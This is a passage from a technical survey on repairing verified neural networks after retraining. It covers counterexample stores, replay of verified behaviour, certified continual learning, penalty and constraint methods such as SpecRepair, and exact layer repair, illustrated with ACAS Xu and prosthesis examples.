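| Constraints used in retraining | Weights (w, b) | f(2) | f(1) | f(−1) | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f(2) ≥ 5 | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
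| f(2) ≥ 5, f(1) ≥ 4 | (2, 2) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| f(1) ≥ 4, f(−1) ≥ 3 | (0.5, 3.5) | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 12.5 |
| all three | (0.67, 3.67) | 5 | 4.33 | 3 | 13.9 |

At (2, 2), f(2) is 6, so the loop drops that constraint. The next repair lowers f(2) to 4.5, which is a point regression. The loop recovers because the check finds the violation and adds the constraint again. With a full store, it would have reached the solution one round earlier, without the regression.

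In the two-weight example with A and B, discarding A's counterexample caused a cycle because A held with zero margin at (0.4, 0.2). This rule would have kept that counterexample.

Some control problems meet the convexity condition. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) keeps the controller fixed and chooses the Lyapunov function V from a family for which the training problem is convex. Each counterexample rules out some of the remaining candidates. The method always ends after finitely many rounds, with either a valid V or a proof that the family contains none.

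With deep networks, even a constraint that the current weights satisfy by a wide margin can be essential. Suppose a network has one weight θ ≥ 0 and its task favours small values. The first counterexample rules out θ below 1, so training moves from 0 to 1. The second rules out values between 0.5 and 2, so training moves to 2. The network now satisfies the first constraint by a margin, and the loop drops it. A third counterexample then rules out values between 1.5 and 3. The remaining constraints allow 0, so the best solution is again 0, the first network that the verifier rejected. This can happen because the second constraint allows two separate ranges of weights, from 0 to 0.5 and from 2 upwards.

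Ordinary retraining also violates the other conditions. It seldom finds the best weights, and its loss can fall from one round to the next. Falsifiers and verifiers that stop early don't report the worst violation. Training with penalties also makes it hard to tell which constraints are slack, since many satisfaction values end up barely above zero.

Clovis Gonzaga and Elijah Polak published dropping rules in 1979 that depend on how large a violation was when the method found it. Under one simple rule of this kind, which works without convexity, the loop permanently keeps every counterexample whose violation was at least v and may drop the others at any time. If retraining always meets the remaining constraints, any two networks rejected for violations of at least v are at least v/L apart, by the same argument as for the full store. Only finitely many such networks fit in a bounded region,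 so the verifier eventually stops finding violations that large, though it may keep finding smaller ones. Ruling out large violations entirely also requires the verifier to report the worst violation in every round.

For a small network, there is little reason to delete any counterexamples. If retraining becomes too slow, it can use only some of the stored counterexamples, such as those with the smallest margins, as long as the loop still tests the network on every stored counterexample after each round. Any that fail again should go back into the training data and stay there.

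## Replaying samples from properties already verified

A counterexample store holds only inputs that have failed, so it doesn't help preserve a property that has always held. *Replay* adds samples of the network's existing good behaviour to the next round's training data. If retraining starts to damage that behaviour, the loss on these samples rises and pushes the weights back towards it.

### Where replayed samples come from

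| Source | What it mainly protects | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original training data | accuracy on the ordinary task | few samples lie in a property's input set |
| Stored counterexamples | points that failed before | none exist for a property that never failed |
| New inputs from a verified property's input set | that property | each may need a target output |

The original training data may include hardly any inputs from a region as small as property 2's. New inputs are easy to draw from that region without the old data, because the property defines its own input set. The old network can supply the target outputs, but this is safe only if a verifier has proved the property for that network; otherwise, training may copy a violation. A simulator can also supply targets. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) generated road scenes with a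 program that placed the cars itself, so every image came with the correct answer. They added the images that a car detector got wrong to the detector's training data.

Copying only the old advisory isn't enough to protect property 2, because the property can fail while the advisory stays the same. Copying all five old scores protects the property at the replayed inputs but also penalises harmless changes. The margin penalty max(0, m − s) avoids both problems and needs no target output.

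Copying full outputs makes more sense for behaviour that no property describes. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, while replaying general text. The model's original training text isn't public, so some runs used another model's training data. Training the model to predict this text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn the new text as well. Training it to keep its old predictions on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. Text the model generated itself worked equally well, so this kind of replay needs no stored data.

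*Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025) also makes a new image classifier imitate the old one. This cut the average regression rate from 1.53% to 0.69% when the random seed changed.

Replay can't help much if the network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on so much text that it had almost no spare capacity left. It could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with replay. A network that is barely large enough for its specification may have the same problem.

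### How much to mix in

No single ratio of new to replayed samples works in every setting. *SuRe* (2025) trained language models on a long sequence of tasks and varied the number of new samples per replayed one from 2 to 16. As replay became rarer, final accuracy fell from 73.4% to 66.6% when the old samples were chosen at random, and from 74.2% to 68.4% when they were the ones the model had predicted worst.

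Too much replay can slow new learning. *Benchmarking Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation Methods in Federated Time Series Forecasting* (2025) varied the share of each task's data kept for replay. Forgetting was close to zero at every setting, but the networks learned new tasks best when the share was 15% for temperature, 20% for fine-particle pollution and 25% for wind speed. Larger shares made learning worse. In a repair loop, the new task is to fix the latest counterexamples, so too much replay would show up as counterexamples that remain after retraining.

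The right amount of replay also depends on how much the new training disturbs the network. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested a small amount of replay on a language model trained many times on the same worked solutions. In one deliberately harsh test, replay left a loss of just over 3 percentage points. In another, it only reduced the loss from 72.9 points to 39.6.

For models that generate text, the replay share can directly determine how much old behaviour survives. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a model whose output is a blend of an old and a new distribution. Training on new data alone drives the old share to zero, and replay changes this only if the old samples enter the training data. In the simplest case, if they make up 10% of the data, the best-fitting blend also has an old share of 10%. Old and new behaviour compete much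 less in a network like those in ACAS Xu, where two properties often cover different inputs and the network can satisfy both completely, so a few replayed samples may be enough to preserve the old property.

Which properties the replayed samples cover matters at least as much as how many samples there are. *RECALL* (2026) retrained a robot-control model on tasks it performed poorly and compared several sets of replayed data. When replay included only old data relevant to those tasks, the success rate on the other tasks was 83.6%, compared with 90.0% for a broader set. A round that repairs property 8 should therefore replay samples from all the verified properties, especially the ones it isn't trying to change.

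Some properties probably need more samples than others. *Replay on Demand* (2026) found that a fixed replay ratio reduces forgetting overall but generally doesn't change which kinds of text a model forgets most. The paper's method concentrates replay on those kinds of text. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that networks are less likely to forget examples they learned quickly. By analogy, a repair loop could draw more samples for properties that took many rounds to repair, have small margins or have regressed before.

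Networks often memorise a small, fixed set of replayed samples. *Rehearsal revealed*, a 2021 paper by Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, notes that replay still helps on other old inputs even then. A loop that replays a property can avoid memorisation by drawing new inputs in every round.

### When replay makes forgetting worse

Replaying a few samples can cause more forgetting than replaying none. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear models in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, and a small example shows how it happens. The model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and all its weights start at zero. It must keep an output of 0 at two old inputs, p = (1, 0, 0) and q = (0.4, 1, 0.2), and learn an output of 1 at a new input, (0, 1, 0). Training moves the weights to the nearest values that fit the training data.

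| Replayed inputs | Weights after training | Output at p | Output at q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| q | (−2, 1, −1) | −2 | 0 |
| p and q | (0, 1, −5) | 0 | 0 |

Training on the new input without replay causes an error of 1 at q. Replaying q removes that error, but the extra weight changes cause an error of 2 at p. Replaying both p and q protects both. If a repair loop replayed only q, the next check would find the violation at p if it covered the old property, and the loop would add p to the counterexample store.

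Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also prove that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen samples increases forgetting on average. They found a similar effect in a small digit classifier that first learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7. Replaying two old images increased forgetting, and replay began to help only with four images. When the classifier learned 0 and 1 first and then 6 and 7, replay helped even with the fewest images.

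Even replaying all the old data may not prevent forgetting. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) analyse a simple network trained on the data from every task so far. They prove that it can still forget an early task if that task's useful pattern is weak compared with the noise the network memorises from later tasks. Learning the tasks with the strongest patterns first can help. They measure forgetting on new samples from the old task, which the network can get wrong even after replaying all the old samples. Similarly, a property can fail on inputs between the replayed ones.

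### Certified continual learning

In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) combine replay with verification. They start with a network that has verified properties and retrain it on new data. Each property has a layer-by-layer certificate like Cheng and Yan's, with an interval for every neuron. The certificates come from DeepPoly, a sound but incomplete verifier.

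The method then works as follows:

1. It draws inputs at random from each property's input set, labels them with the old network and adds them to the new data. Pham and Sun use five such synthesised samples for each ACAS Xu network and ten per certificate for the other networks. They keep the numbers small because these samples can distort the network's ordinary behaviour.
2. During training, a regulariser penalises neurons that leave their intervals. It applies only to inputs from the property's input set.
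3. After each epoch, the method checks whether every layer still maps its intervals into those of the next layer. If one doesn't, DeepPoly tries to verify the property again and produce a new certificate.
4. If that fails too, the method tries to restore the old certificate by changing biases, which are the constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs. Pham and Sun call this *clipping*.

The regulariser probably has few samples to act on, mainly the five or ten synthesised ones, because ordinary training data rarely lies in a property's input set. The penalty also jumps at the edge of the interval, because it is zero inside and equals the squared distance from the interval's midpoint outside. A value just past the edge gets a penalty of about 6.5 if the interval runs from −3.35 to 1.75, but only about 0.03 if it runs from 2.04 to 2.39. The same tiny overshoot can therefore be penalised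 over 200 times as heavily on one neuron as on another.

Clipping needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose that a neuron outputs w·z + b, where z holds the previous layer's values and b is the bias, and that its interval runs from l to u. The bias must then satisfy

l − min(w·z) ≤ b ≤ u − max(w·z)

where the minimum and maximum are over the previous layer's intervals. The method sets b halfway between the two limits. Changing the bias shifts the neuron's range without narrowing it, so clipping works only if the range of w·z is narrower than the interval.

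### Restoring property 3 on an ACAS Xu network

Under property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. Pham and Sun trained their own versions of the 45 networks, which choose the advisory with the highest score, and verified property 3 on 42 of them. They then retrained these 42 on inputs covered by property 10, for which the network must advise "clear of conflict".

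On one of these networks, retraining broke the property. In the old certificate, the score for clear of conflict was at most 1.75 and the score for weak right was at least 2.04. Weak right therefore always led by at least 0.288, and clear of conflict could never be the highest score. After retraining, the limits on the two biases were impossible to meet:

| Score | Lower limit on bias | Upper limit on bias |
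| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear of conflict | −0.13 | −1.14 |
| Weak right | 1.34 | −0.05 |

The method therefore relaxed the intervals using *Craig interpolation*. Given a statement P that implies a statement Q, this technique finds an intermediate statement that follows from P, implies Q and uses only variables that appear in both. Here P is the old certificate's set of output intervals and Q is property 3. The solver found that the weak right score must exceed the clear of conflict score by at least 0.288. As long as this holds, weak right can rise, clear of conflict can fall, and the other three scores can take any value.

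The method therefore doubled the upper end of the weak-right interval, from 2.39 to 4.77, and the lower end of the clear-of-conflict interval, from −3.35 to −6.70. The bias for clear of conflict could now lie between −3.48 and −1.14 (midpoint −2.31), and the bias for weak right between 1.34 and 2.34 (midpoint 1.84). The repaired network satisfies property 3, but its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%.

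Choosing the halfway values may explain part of this loss. They give weak right a guaranteed lead of 1.96, nearly seven times the original 0.288. Biases of −1.14 and 1.34 would have restored the original lead with a smaller shift between the two scores. Because a bias affects every input, the larger shift also makes the network less likely to advise clear of conflict when that is correct. Widening the intervals by larger factors reduced this network's accuracy much further.

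### Results on four datasets

Pham and Sun also tested three other kinds of network. The MNIST networks learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with new neurons added for the second group. Their properties require the classification to stay the same under small changes to 25 chosen images. The CIFAR10 networks had the same design but classified photographs of objects. A Census network predicted people's income, and its ten fairness properties require the same prediction for two people who differ only in gender.

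The table gives the number of properties that survived retraining, followed by accuracy.

| Retraining data and method | ACAS Xu (42 properties) | MNIST (25) | CIFAR10 (25) | Census (10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New data only | 37; 89.3% | 0; 46.9% | 0; 37.0% | 10; 81.9% |
| New data and synthesised samples | 41; 89.5% | 25; 75.3% | 25; 29.6% | 10; 83.5% |
| New data and 20% of old data | 42; 90.8% | 23; 93.0% | 4; 46.8% | 10; 84.1% |
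| Full method | 42; 89.4% | 25; 74.7% | 25; 33.0% | 10; 82.6% |
| Full method and 20% of old data | 42; 90.7% | 25; 93.2% | 25; 39.8% | 10; 84.1% |

Ordinary retraining lost 55 of the 102 properties. Adding the synthesised samples preserved all but one of these, and clipping restored the property on the one network that needed it. The regulariser had no visible effect on how many properties were preserved.

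Old training data did much more for accuracy, particularly on MNIST, but on CIFAR10 it preserved only four of the 25 properties. It makes sense to use both sources when both are available, but adding the full method to the old data lowered CIFAR10 accuracy by seven points, and Pham and Sun think the regulariser is the likely cause. They didn't test synthesised samples and old data together without it, which would have shown whether the regulariser was worth including.

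The image properties were also fairly easy to protect by replay. Each covers only tiny changes to one image, so ten samples from its input set are almost copies of that image. A few samples might not protect property 2 nearly as well, because its input set is much larger.

Training took only about 9% longer on ACAS Xu and 7% longer on CIFAR10 than with new data alone. Verification would take more time on larger networks.

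Another experiment retrained an MNIST network four times, adding two digits each time. The full method kept all 25 original certificates to the end, but overall accuracy fell to 34.2%. The final network recognised 64.4% of zeros, 78.1% of ones and over 95% of the newest digits, 8 and 9. It recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7, which had neither certificates nor replayed data in the last stage. When the method replayed 20% of the old data, accuracy stayed at 89.5% and all the certificates survived. Ordinary retraining with the same share of old data reached 90.1%, but the number of properties the network satisfied went from 25 to 22, 24, 24 and back to 25. At least three properties therefore regressed and later recovered without deliberate repair.

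### What the soundness theorem covers

Pham and Sun prove that every certificate that remains after clipping is valid, but their method drops any certificate it can't restore. The theorem holds even for a network that has lost all its certificates, so it doesn't rule out regressions. The perfect scores in the table are experimental results, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. To detect a regression, the user has to compare the list of certificates before and after retraining.

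Clipping processes certificates one at a time, so their order can affect which ones survive. At each step, it looks for biases that suit all the certificates accepted so far. If it finds none, it removes the newest certificate. Someone using this method should therefore put the most important properties first.

If retraining adds output neurons, the property also needs a new proof that includes their scores. For example, a certificate for a network that recognises the digits 0 to 4 has no intervals for the scores of 5 to 9, so it can't rule out that the enlarged network classifies a 0 as a 6, even if every old neuron stays within its interval.

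A complete verifier might still prove a property whose certificate the method dropped, but a proof that splits the problem into cases couldn't be stored as one interval per neuron. In *Proof Certificates for Neural Network Retraining*, Kern and Teuber proposed a student project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology on certificates from complete verifiers. One of their open questions is whether such a certificate could guide retraining so that the certificate stays valid for the new network.

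### Guarantees before retraining

Pham and Sun's method checks only during or after training whether a property has survived. More recent methods compute a region of weights in which the old behaviour is guaranteed, and then keep every update inside it. The method in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) can use replayed samples to compute this region. With samples from all earlier tasks, it can compute a single region that works for all of them, instead of intersecting the separate regions from earlier stages. In the paper's hardest MNIST test, where the network must tell apart all the digits seen so far, the method with a buffer of 15,000 old samples was more accurate than A-GEM, a replay method without such guarantees.

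However, the guarantee is about average accuracy on a task, not about every input. With N randomly drawn samples and 95% confidence, the true error rate can exceed the certified rate on the samples by at most

√(ln 20 / 2N)

This is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 1.0 for 15,000. The samples must be drawn at random from the task, so a store of counterexamples doesn't qualify.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) guarantees safety for every relevant input in small grid worlds, where a network chooses each move. It lists every state in which some move is unsafe, along with all the safe moves, and computes a region of weights for which the network always picks a safe one. Within that region, the network can still change which safe move it picks. This works because the grid has finitely many states. A property over continuous inputs needs bounds that cover its whole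 input set, as in Pham and Sun's certificates.

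## Constraints instead of loss terms

Replay protects an earlier repair only through the loss, so training will break the repair if doing so lowers the rest of the loss by enough. A constraint prevents this, but methods differ in how strictly they enforce it. The loosest only penalize violations, while the strictest return a network only if it handles every listed counterexample correctly.

The earlier two-weight network, f(x) = wx + b, shows the differences. Its weights (w, b) start at (0, 0). Property A requires f(2) ≥ 1 and property B requires f(1) ≤ 0. Repairing them in turn moved the weights very slowly towards (1, −1), the nearest weights that satisfy both. Let the ordinary task be to stay near the original weights, with the loss J = ½(w² + b²).

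### Loss terms with a fixed weight

The simplest method adds the violations to the task loss:

minimise J(θ) + μ Σᵢ max(0, −s(θ, xᵢ))

Here s(θ, xᵢ) is the satisfaction value at the i-th listed counterexample, and μ is a weight chosen before training. With μ = 1, the minimum is at (0.6, −0.2). A holds there, but f(1) is 0.4, so B fails. Lowering f(1) further would increase some terms of the loss by more than it would decrease others. At μ = 2, B still fails by 0.2, and both properties hold only when μ is at least 3.

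How large μ must be depends on which counterexamples are in the list. Suppose μ is 0.3 and the list contains only A's counterexample. Training reaches (0.4, 0.2), where A holds. B fails the next check, so its counterexample is added to the list. Training with the same μ now ends at (0.3, 0), where B fails by 0.3 and A fails again, by 0.4, even though A's counterexample was in the list the whole time.

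Many losses square the violation, and then no finite weight removes it completely, because the gradient of the square shrinks with the violation while the task loss keeps pushing the other way. With the term (μ/2)·max(0, −s)², A on its own still fails by 1/(1 + 5μ), which is 0.002 for μ = 100. Requiring a small margin fixes this if μ is large enough.

### Raising the weights until every counterexample passes

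SpecRepair, the tool of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, adjusts the weights itself. Its retraining algorithm receives the network, the task data and loss, and a list of counterexamples, each with the property it violates. It then works as follows:

1. It gives each counterexample a weight μᵢ of 1.
2. It defines a function cᵢ(θ) for each one, which is the satisfaction value at that input for weights θ.
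3. While any listed counterexample fails, it trains the network on J(θ) + Σᵢ μᵢ max(0, −cᵢ(θ)), starting from the current weights.
4. After each training run, it tests every listed counterexample and doubles the weight of each one that still fails.
5. Once they all pass, it returns the network.

On the two-weight network, this takes four training runs if each run finds the minimum:

| Run | μ for A | μ for B | Weights (w, b) | s_A | s_B |
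| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.6, −0.2) | 0 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The failures alternate here too, since doubling B's weight breaks A in run 2. But the weights never go back down, so both soon become large enough.

The guarantee comes from the test in step 3, not from the penalty. When the algorithm returns a network, every listed counterexample passes, but unlisted ones can still reappear. The weights also reset to 1 at the start of the next round, so the algorithm may have to repeat the same doublings. If two properties are incompatible, or training is stuck at a poor local minimum, the weights keep doubling until time runs out and the algorithm returns no network.

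### SpecRepair against DL2 and nRepair

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other tools on ACAS Xu. DL2, by Fischer and colleagues, adds logical requirements to the training loss with a fixed weight. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues ran it with five weights between 0.01 and 0.5. nRepair, by Dong and colleagues, sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. Minimal modification uses a verifier to search for the smallest change to the network's weights that removes the violations. The time limit was three hours, and a verifier checked each final network.

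| Tool | Proved | Failed | Unknown | Timed out | Median accuracy | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 573 seconds |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 10 seconds |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 10,841 seconds |
| Minimal modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | – | 10,832 seconds |

(The detailed results list 36 instances, but the paper's own summary table gives 35 in its caption and for minimal modification.)

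SpecRepair made 28 repairs and DL2 made three, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of SpecRepair's rising weights, because the two methods differ in other ways. DL2 has cross-entropy, a loss for classification, built in, while SpecRepair uses whatever loss suits the task. When Bauer-Marquart and colleagues gave DL2 a task loss instead, it repaired nothing. DL2 also runs for a large number of iterations without testing whether the property holds.

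A fixed weight can also be enough. In 100 robustness repairs of a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, DL2 succeeded every time and SpecRepair succeeded 88 times. However, the median accuracy was 61.8% for DL2's networks and 69.6% for SpecRepair's.

The accuracy medians cover only successful repairs, so DL2's figure for ACAS Xu comes from three networks. On networks that both tools repaired, SpecRepair still kept more of the original advisories than DL2, with 98.7% against 93.4% on N₂,₂ and 99.4% against 96.0% on N₄,₃.

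nRepair proved one more instance than SpecRepair and was much faster, but it changed the scores far more. The median of the average score errors was 1,996, compared with 0.1 for SpecRepair. Property 1 caps the clear-of-conflict score at 1,500, so a change of that size could easily break it. The comparison can't show whether this happened, because 35 of the 36 instances contain only one property. On the instance with five properties, SpecRepair and nRepair timed out and DL2 failed.

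### Lagrange multipliers

The method of Lagrange multipliers also gives each constraint its own weight, but that weight can fall as well as rise. It minimises

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − Σᵢ λᵢ·s(θ, xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

and then updates each multiplier λᵢ with a step size ρ:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − ρ·s(θ, xᵢ))

A constraint's multiplier rises in proportion to the size of any violation and falls when the constraint is satisfied with a margin. A constraint that is no longer binding therefore stops affecting the training, whereas SpecRepair's weights stay high until the end of the round.

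In the two-weight example, the multipliers settle at 2 for A and 3 for B, and 3 is also the smallest fixed weight that worked earlier. With ρ = 0.2 and multipliers that start at zero, the first update gives (0.4, 0.2), where A holds and B fails by 0.6. The second gives (0.28, 0.08), where both fail by 0.36. Both violations are below 0.01 only after 129 updates. An earlier repair can therefore fail for most of the run, so the method needs the same final test as SpecRepair.

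Multipliers that keep growing are a sign that properties conflict. If A requires f(1) ≥ 1 and B requires f(1) ≤ 0, the sum of their multipliers rises by at least ρ with every update. In a deep network, though, multipliers can also fail to settle when the properties are compatible. The loss and the satisfaction values aren't convex, so there may be no multipliers for which minimising L gives acceptable weights.

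### Gradient projection

Penalties and multipliers act on a violation only after it occurs, whereas gradient projection adjusts each training step in advance so that it doesn't worsen the repaired properties, at least to first order. The best-known version is gradient episodic memory, which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017 for networks that learn one task after another. It stores some examples from each earlier task and looks for a step that doesn't increase the loss on any of those tasks. In a repair loop, the satisfaction values at stored inputs can replace the losses.

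Let g be the direction in which training would move the weights, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the satisfaction value at stored input i. The method uses the closest direction v that reduces none of these values:

minimise ½‖v − g‖² subject to v · gᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Suppose there is one stored input, with gradient g₁. If g · g₁ is already zero or more, v is simply g. Otherwise the closest allowed direction lies on the boundary, where v · g₁ = 0, and it differs from g only by a multiple of g₁. Writing v = g + c·g₁ and solving for c gives

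v = g − (g · g₁ / ‖g₁‖²)·g₁

In the two-weight example, repairing A means moving along g = (2, 1), and B's gradient is (−1, −1). Their inner product is −3 and B's gradient has squared length 2, so

v = (2, 1) + 1.5·(−1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5)

Moving in this direction keeps f(1) at 0, so B holds throughout. Each unit of v raises A's satisfaction value by 0.5, so moving two units reaches (1, −1), where both properties hold.

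Projection slows progress because it keeps only a fraction 1 − cos² of A's gain, where cos is the cosine between the two gradients. Here that fraction is 10%, so A's gain is 0.5 instead of 5. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, v is zero and training stops.

With several stored inputs, v comes from a quadratic program that can be solved with one variable per stored input, however large the network is. Projecting against each input in turn isn't enough, because a later projection can undo an earlier one. A-GEM, a faster variant, combines all the stored examples into a single gradient, so a gain at one input can offset a loss at another.

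The example works perfectly because f is linear in its weights. In a deep network, the gradients change as the weights move. For example, suppose the two-layer network f(x) = u·v·x, with weights u and v, must satisfy f(1) ≥ 1. The weights (1, 1) just satisfy this, and the gradient there is (1, 1). A step of (0.5, −0.5) is at right angles to the gradient, so projection allows it. But at the new weights, (1.5, 0.5), f(1) is 0.75. Ten steps a tenth as long, with the gradient recomputed before each, leave f(1) at about 0.978. Smaller steps therefore reduce the violation but don't eliminate it.

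These small losses can add up, because the condition v · gᵢ ≥ 0 only stops a satisfaction value from falling further and doesn't bring it back up. A better condition for repair is

s(θ, xᵢ) + η·(v · gᵢ) ≥ m

where η is the step size and m the required margin. It forces a violated input to recover and lets an input with plenty of margin give some up.

Projection also protects only the stored inputs. If B covered every x from 1 to 1.5 and the loop had stored only x = 1, the same repair would reach (1, −1) and break B at 1.5, where f would be 0.5. Even at stored inputs, the optimiser can undo the protection. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, which can turn a harmless direction into a harmful one, so projecting the final update is safer than projecting the gradient.

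### Solving for the output layer

If only the output layer may change, repair can be exact. The earlier layers turn a stored input x into fixed values h(x), and the outputs are W·h(x) + b. Any requirement that one score exceed another is then linear in W and b, and the repair problem is

minimise ‖ΔW‖ subject to s(W + ΔW, xᵢ) ≥ m for every stored input i

This is a linear program if ‖ΔW‖ is the largest change to any weight, and a quadratic program if it is the sum of the squared changes. Boetius and colleagues used a quadratic program for their straight-line models. Standard solvers handle both kinds. In the two-weight example, either measure gives (1, −1) immediately. As long as the list contains every past counterexample, none of them can return.

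A solver can also prove that the listed requirements conflict. For example, f(1) ≥ 1 and −f(1) ≥ 0 add up to 0 ≥ 1, so no weights can satisfy both. If both requirements were equally weighted loss terms, training would end at (0, 0), and the only sign of the conflict would be a loss that had stopped falling, which looks much like slow training.

Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, put this into a repair loop that keeps every counterexample and always modifies the original network, not the latest one. On an ACAS Xu network, the first two repairs each changed one weight and the third changed two, all by about 0.003 or less. They stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was checking the third repair. Verification was therefore the slow part, and it has become much faster since.

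The smallest change to the weights isn't necessarily the least harmful one. Goldberger and colleagues also studied watermarks, which are inputs with odd answers that a network's maker can use to prove ownership. They searched for the smallest change to the output layer that would alter the answers to chosen watermarks. The network originally recognised digits with 97% accuracy. When they minimised the largest change to any weight, accuracy averaged 87% after altering one watermark, 59% after five, and 9.5% after 25. When they minimised the sum of the absolute changes, it averaged 94% after one and 86% after five. In one run, altering five watermarks also changed the answers to 75 others. The solver could change the answers to other inputs because it had no constraints on them.

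### Repairing a hidden layer

Changing only the output layer may not be enough. A hidden layer offers more freedom, but changing it can switch later units of the form max(0, …) on or off, so the outputs are no longer linear in the weights.

Goldberger and colleagues swap the roles of inputs and weights. For a fixed counterexample, they build a new network whose inputs are the weight changes, and a verifier searches for changes that produce an acceptable output. Each additional counterexample needs its own copy of the later layers, and verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. This minimal modification method timed out on every ACAS Xu instance in the SpecRepair comparison.

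*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) keeps the problem linear by giving the network two copies of its weights. One copy determines which hidden units are on, and the other computes the values. The repair changes only one layer, in the second copy. Since this can't switch any unit on or off, the outputs are exactly linear in the changed weights, and a linear program finds the smallest repair or proves that no repair of this layer exists.

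This also makes it possible to repair a whole region. With max(0, …) units, the input space divides into pieces on which the network is linear, and the repair does not move those pieces. A linear function meets a linear requirement on an entire piece if it meets it at the corners. In a small example, the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The network bends at x = 1, so it is enough to check 0.5, 1 and 1.5, where the outputs are −0.5, −1 and −1. Changing one weight by −0.2 makes them −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which repairs the whole interval.

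Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method, called PRDNN, on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights. The repair set was 752 difficult photographs, of which the network classified only 18.6% correctly. Seven of the ten layers they tried had a repair that fixed every photograph, two provably had none, and the search timed out on the other. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning took at least 82 minutes and reduced accuracy by at least 13.4 points. The 5.3-point figure somewhat understates the drop, because they chose the best layer using the same images on which they measured it.

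On ACAS Xu, PRDNN repaired property 8 of N₂,₉ on ten two-dimensional slices of its input set in 21.2 seconds. A repair existed only for the last layer. All 5,466 sampled inputs that had been correct stayed correct, whereas fine-tuning broke 650 of them. But 290 of 5,466 other counterexamples to property 8 remained, so the network still violated the property. For networks of this size, finding the linear pieces is practical only in two dimensions, and property 8's input set has five. PRDNN left many other properties violated in the experiments by Yang, Chi and colleagues, presumably because the constraints did not include them.

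The repaired network also has an unusual structure, and its output can jump where two linear pieces meet. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, rule out PRDNN for robot control for this reason. They work with a motorised ankle prosthesis, whose network predicts the ankle angle from sensors on the leg. Their method keeps the ordinary network structure and lets hidden units switch. For each hidden unit and sample, a variable φ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If z is the value entering the unit, and it always lies between l and u, the unit's output h must satisfy

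h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z − l(1 − φ), h ≤ u·φ

With φ = 1 these conditions force h = z, and with φ = 0 they force h = 0. The solver minimises the squared training error plus the largest weight change, while meeting the safety requirements at every listed sample they apply to. This is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which is much harder to solve than an ordinary quadratic program. A single layer of 32 hidden units with 150 samples needs 4,800 binary variables.

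The table shows averages over 50 runs. The first percentage in each pair is the share of violations in separate test data that the method fixed, and the second is the share of safe test samples that it broke.

| Requirement | Exact repair | Fine-tuning | Retraining from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ankle angle within limits | 99%; 0.09% (233 s) | 97%; 0.95% (25 s) | 98%; 0.65% (127 s) |
| Limited change per time step | 98%; 0.19% (112 s) | 88%; 2.47% (8 s) | 98%; 0.28% (101 s) |
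| No harmful combination of joint angles | 93%; 0.11% (480 s) | 72%; 0.27% (18 s) | 76%; 0.12% (180 s) |

Exact repair broke the fewest samples each time, but for the last two requirements its advantage over retraining was smaller than the variation between runs. It still broke some samples because its guarantee covers only the listed ones.

For the last two requirements, the output layer had no repair, but the layer before it did. An infeasible result therefore applies only to the layer being repaired and doesn't show that the properties themselves conflict.

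Solving time grows quickly with problem size. Majd and colleagues stopped a repair with 256 units per layer and 1,000 samples after ten hours and used the best solution found by then. With 64 units per layer, a full repair took six hours. Changing only ten well-chosen units took 30 minutes and gave almost the same result (an objective value of 42.99, against 40.29 for the full repair), but some randomly chosen sets of ten units allowed no repair.

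Majd and colleagues also propose a loop with a verifier. In each round of their pseudocode, the solver gets only the verifier's new counterexamples, so it may undo earlier repairs even though each solution is exact. Passing all the counterexamples found so far would require more binary variables.

### Constraints that cover a whole input set

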